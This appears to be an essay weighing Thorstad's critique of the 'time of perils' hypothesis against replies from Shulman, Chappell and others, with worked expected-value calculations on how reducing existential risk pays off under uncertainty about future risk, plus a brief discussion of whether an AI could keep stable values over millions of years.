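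Lasting safety may not require a singularity. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI of roughly human ability, and its argument relies on copying, error correction and large numbers of AIs rather than the godlike intelligence Thorstad expects. Slower progress would still make safety harder to reach. It would give rival powers time to develop, as Thorstad notes, so a single dominant institution would be less likely. It would also lengthen the dangerous period, and at 20% risk per century, each extra century would reduce the expected value of the safe future by a fifth.

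### Would an AI keep good values for millions of years?

One commenter on the Forum doubted that an AI that began with good values would keep them for several million years, or that it could cooperate with AI systems in distant colonies whose values had changed. Thorstad raised a related worry there, that risk might fall by several orders of magnitude but occasionally flare up again. If risk returned to 20% for one century in every hundred, humanity could expect to last only about 500 centuries, even if the other centuries carried no risk.

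Copying an AI and having many systems vote protects well against random changes, but less well against a mistake that all the copies share. Restarting the original AI also restores its original mistakes. An AI must also learn in order to handle new situations, and learning might change its values if they are scattered among many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a cautious institution could avoid the experiences most likely to cause drift, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. That might preserve its values, but it would also keep them from improving, and an institution that stopped developing technology too early could not leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

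Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth. They also think it more likely than not that one could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations. They admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the intended values.

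## Is a small chance of lasting safety enough?

Nobody can show that civilisation will become safe for thousands of centuries, but the astronomical value thesis may not require this. If a safe future would be worth a million times as much as this century, even a small chance of it could be worth a lot. Shulman made a similar argument in a 2022 comment, whose list of protections is quoted in the Forum wiki's entry *Time of perils*. He thinks civilisation has a better than even chance of reaching a robust state. He puts the risk in that state at about one in a million per century, mainly from encounters with aliens, leaving aside the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone could switch off. He argues that critics of the thesis would have to be well over 99% confident that civilisation won't reach such a state.

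### Why the lowest plausible risk matters most

Shulman borrowed this reasoning from the economist Martin Weitzman, who asked how to value distant benefits when nobody knows the right discount rate. At a high rate, a benefit in a thousand years counts for almost nothing, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the possibility that the rate is low. A risk of extinction works like a discount rate. Suppose the risk in every century is equally likely to be 20% or one in a million. The expected value of the future is then about 500,000v, half of what it would be if the lower risk were certain. At a steady risk of 10%, which is about the average of the two, the future would be worth only 9v.

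Economists dispute Weitzman's result. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the highest plausible rate dominates if one maximises a project's expected future value instead of its expected present value. That puzzle doesn't arise for survival, because the chance of surviving to a given century is the average of the chances under each hypothesis. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Forum, likewise argues that a constant discount rate is right only for someone who is sure that the extinction rate is fixed.

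Survival would also be evidence that the risk had been low. One commenter on the Forum compared civilisation to a basketball team that forecasters expect to win 30% of its games. If it wins more than half of them, it was probably better than they thought. Suppose the risk per century is constant, with a 1% chance that it is one in a million and a 99% chance that it is 20%. If humanity survives 21 centuries, the low figure is slightly more likely than not, and after 40 centuries its probability is about 99%. This doesn't make anyone more likely to survive, but it means that a constant 20% is the wrong forecast for the centuries that people live to see.

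What does this do for an action today? Suppose the risk is 20% this century and, with probability p, one in a million in every later century. Otherwise it stays at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and surviving into a safe future is worth a million v. The cut is therefore worth about

0.02 × 1,000,000v × p = 20,000v × p,

plus the usual 0.1v or so from the possibility that the danger never ends. The main term is 10,000v if p is 50%, 200v if p is 1% and 0.2v if p is 1 in 100,000. Going from certainty to 50% hardly matters, as Shulman says, but one can be much less confident than that.

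### Danger and safety have to occur in the same world

A small chance of a long future is not enough by itself. Suppose the risk never changes but nobody knows what it is, again with a 99% chance that it is 20% and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The future is then worth about 10,000v in expectation. But a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only 0.1v overall, because it is worth 0.1v at either level of risk.

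Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer here. The average risk this century is 19.8%, so a 10% cut adds about two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth about 10,000v on average. The product is 198v, roughly two thousand times too high. A commenter on the Forum warned against this mistake, which combines the risk averted in worlds that are doomed anyway with the long future of worlds that were never in danger. In the earlier example with p at 1%, this century's risk was also about 20% and there was also a 1% chance of a long future, but the cut was worth 200v because the danger now and the safety later belonged to the same possible world.

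A permanent 10% cut, by contrast, is worth about 1,100v under the same uncertainty about a constant risk, compared with 0.56v if the risk were certainly 20%. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance that the world was already safe. In that case, cutting the tiny risk by a tenth adds more than a hundred thousand centuries to humanity's expected future.

This helps the case for permanent risk reduction only if the reduction is extremely persistent. If the cut lasted a million years, the possibility of a safe world would contribute about 10v, and if it lasted ten thousand years, only 0.1v. The action would also have to work against whatever risks remain in a very safe world, so a treaty on engineered diseases would not help if the remaining risk came from hostile aliens.

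### Thorstad's answer

In the comments on his 2022 Forum post, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis, with a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards, would give astronomical value on many assumptions. With constant value and the figures above, that chance would give only 0.02v, so those assumptions would have to include a future that is either much better than the present or even safer than Shulman expects.

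Thorstad's answer has four parts. The first is that discounts accumulate. Suppose the best longtermist action initially looks 10^15 times better than the best alternative. If the time of perils hypothesis has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, the advantage falls to 10^10. Doubts about the right moral theory might reduce it by another factor of ten, and the possibility that the future will be bad might do the same. Thorstad doesn't expect any single doubt to refute longtermism, but thinks that many together might. How much discounting longtermism can withstand depends heavily on how good the future could be. With constant value and p at 1%, the cut is worth 200v, and a further discount by a factor of 1,000 would leave 0.2v. If value later levelled off at a billion times today's, the same discount would make little difference.

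Thorstad also says the form of the hypothesis matters, because the danger might return. The following table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk under three versions of the safe future. Each value includes about 0.1v from the possibility that the danger never ends.

| Chance of the safer future | One in a million per century | 1 in 10,000 per century | No risk, except 20% in one century out of every hundred |
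|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000v | 100v | 5v |
| 1% | 200v | 2.1v | 0.2v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Muñoz Morán found that a return of danger lowered the value of reducing risk much less than in Thorstad's version. His model includes a case with two "great filters", or dangerous periods, separated by a long safe one. The later filter might be the dying Sun or a meeting with unfriendly aliens. He reports that on the default settings a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk by only about 25%, and his detailed results give a little under 20%. The loss is small because the second filter adds only one more century at 20% risk. Ten such centuries would remove nearly 90% of the expected value of whatever lies beyond them, and in Thorstad's version the dangerous centuries keep recurring without end.

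A second filter, or dangerous period, can make a persistent risk reduction more valuable. With constant value, cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth for 2,000 years is worth 114 days of today's world with one filter and 139 days with two, because the reduction is still in effect when the second arrives. If the reduction lasts 500 years or less, the second filter lowers its value.

### How surprising would lasting safety be?

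The other two parts of Thorstad's answer are that someone who needs only a small probability still has to argue for it, and that the hypothesis starts with a very low one. Under this hypothesis, risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, will soon fall to almost nothing and will stay there forever. Quantities in nature seldom follow that path. He suggests that, before hearing any arguments, one might give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million, or perhaps one in a billion.

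One commenter replied that every hypothesis open to a pessimist is surprising. If risk had always been 20% per century, our species would have had less than one chance in 10^290 of lasting its 300,000 years. So risk must have been low in the past, and the pessimist believes it is high now. It will then either stay high or fall. Both possibilities include the recent rise, which is most of what makes them surprising, so the commenter saw no reason to think a fall is 100,000 times less likely than permanently high risk.

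Another commenter replied that a fall in risk helps the astronomical value thesis only if it is quick, deep and lasting. Risk might also rise steadily, oscillate or wander at random. If big changes are rare, the present level is more likely to continue than to change again soon. The first commenter conceded some of this and accepted that one might start out 90% to 99.9% confident that the hypothesis is false, but not 99.999%.

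The same commenter compared existential risk with dangers to individual people. After someone shoots at you and misses, your risk of death soon returns to normal, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death repeatedly over a long period. But a person's risk also rarely falls far below where it started. The comparison supports the claim that the danger will end more than the claim that extraordinary safety will follow. Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred times Shulman's figure for a robust state. A 1% chance of safety at that level adds only 2v to the value of the cut.

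The commenter also offered a bet in which Thorstad would receive $1 if he kept his view for ten years and pay $2,000 if he came to think it more likely than not that we live in a time of perils. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1 in 100,000 chance should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that evidence will take them past 50%, so they should find the bet very attractive. But Thorstad had used the 1 in 100,000 figure only as an illustration, and another commenter objected that people also change their minds for cultural reasons.

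### Staking much on tiny probabilities

The philosopher Richard Chappell revived the argument in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). He argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% looks like, unless an equally large possibility on the other side cancels it out. Thorstad therefore needs to show more than that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Chappell is right about this, and Thorstad's 2022 concession implied as much. They still disagree about how small the probability is.

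A commenter called tobycrisford objected that Chappell's view also requires extreme confidence, because anyone who gives a vast future a 10% chance must think extinction extremely unlikely in most of its centuries. The commenter withdrew the objection after working out that risk doesn't need to fall so steeply. If the risk is a fifth this century, a sixth in the next, a seventh in the one after, and so on, extinction is eventually certain, but the expected length of the future is infinite. This doesn't require much confidence, because a civilisation that has survived for N centuries has good reason to think its risk per century is not far above 1/N.

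But the expected length grows extremely slowly. If every century has the same value, the next billion years are worth only about 58v on these assumptions, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 1.5v. If the value of each century instead grows linearly, the same cut is worth about a million v. A gradual decline in risk can therefore support the astronomical value thesis, but only if later centuries are also more valuable.

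The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a bolder version of the argument in December 2025, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The post supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to nearly zero, and only a 10% chance that, if someone averts a catastrophe now, humanity survives until then. Together these make reducing risk 100 times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10^52 people. The post does little to justify either figure beyond suggesting that very advanced AI might make extinction practically impossible. But the second figure is less optimistic than it sounds, since it is about the chance of surviving ten centuries at 20% risk per century.

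A commenter replied that this makes the case for reducing risk depend on a technology that could both kill everyone and remove every other danger, which won't persuade people who don't believe in superintelligence. Another pointed out that, in ordinary life, expected payoffs often fall as the promised reward gets larger. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this reply, arguing that low probability offsets high value only if probability falls at least as fast as value rises, and that even a little doubt about whether it does makes the expected value large again.

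Bentham's Bulldog accepts that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds gives the future infinite expected value. But as one commenter noted, some chance of that outcome remains whatever anyone does. Every action would then have infinite expected value, and we could no longer choose between actions by comparing their expected values.

Thorstad replied on 26 December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance that God rewards believers is reason enough to believe. Critics of the wager can invent a god who punishes believers. One could also imagine a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities, because they are incompatible with one another. Thorstad thinks it is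 not obvious that the strong time of perils hypothesis deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15.

Chappell replied in the comments that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, and that he used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. The comparison does seem unfair to the time of perils. Thorstad counts the height of today's risk and the speed, depth and permanence of its later fall as separate demanding claims. But the pessimist already accepts that risk is high now, and a single cause, such as an AI-run institution of the kind Shulman describes, could make the fall fast, deep and permanent, so one can't simply multiply four small probabilities together. Thorstad can still reasonably ask for evidence that such a cause is likely, and neither Chappell's post nor Bentham's Bulldog's supplies much.

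Some people would object even if p were known, because they reject *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny chance of enormous value can outweigh a certain and substantial good. Thorstad notes that proposed thresholds for ignoring a probability range from around 1 in 100,000 (Condorcet) to one in a million (the mathematician Émile Borel) to about 5 in 10^16 (the philosopher Bradley Monton). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that reducing existential risk isn't fanatical. People wear seat belts to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, and Greaves and MacAskill think a billion dollars of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. Thorstad answers that the chance of a vast benefit gets much smaller once we account for doubts about the time of perils and about moral theory.

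In the example with p at 1%, a 10% cut has a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and a safe future. A cut of one ten-thousandth has a 1 in 5 million chance but is still worth 0.2v, or twenty years of life for the whole of humanity. Under Borel's rule, that cut would be worthless. But a thousand such cuts together would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, so a government funding all of them would pass Borel's test, even though a person contributing just one would not.
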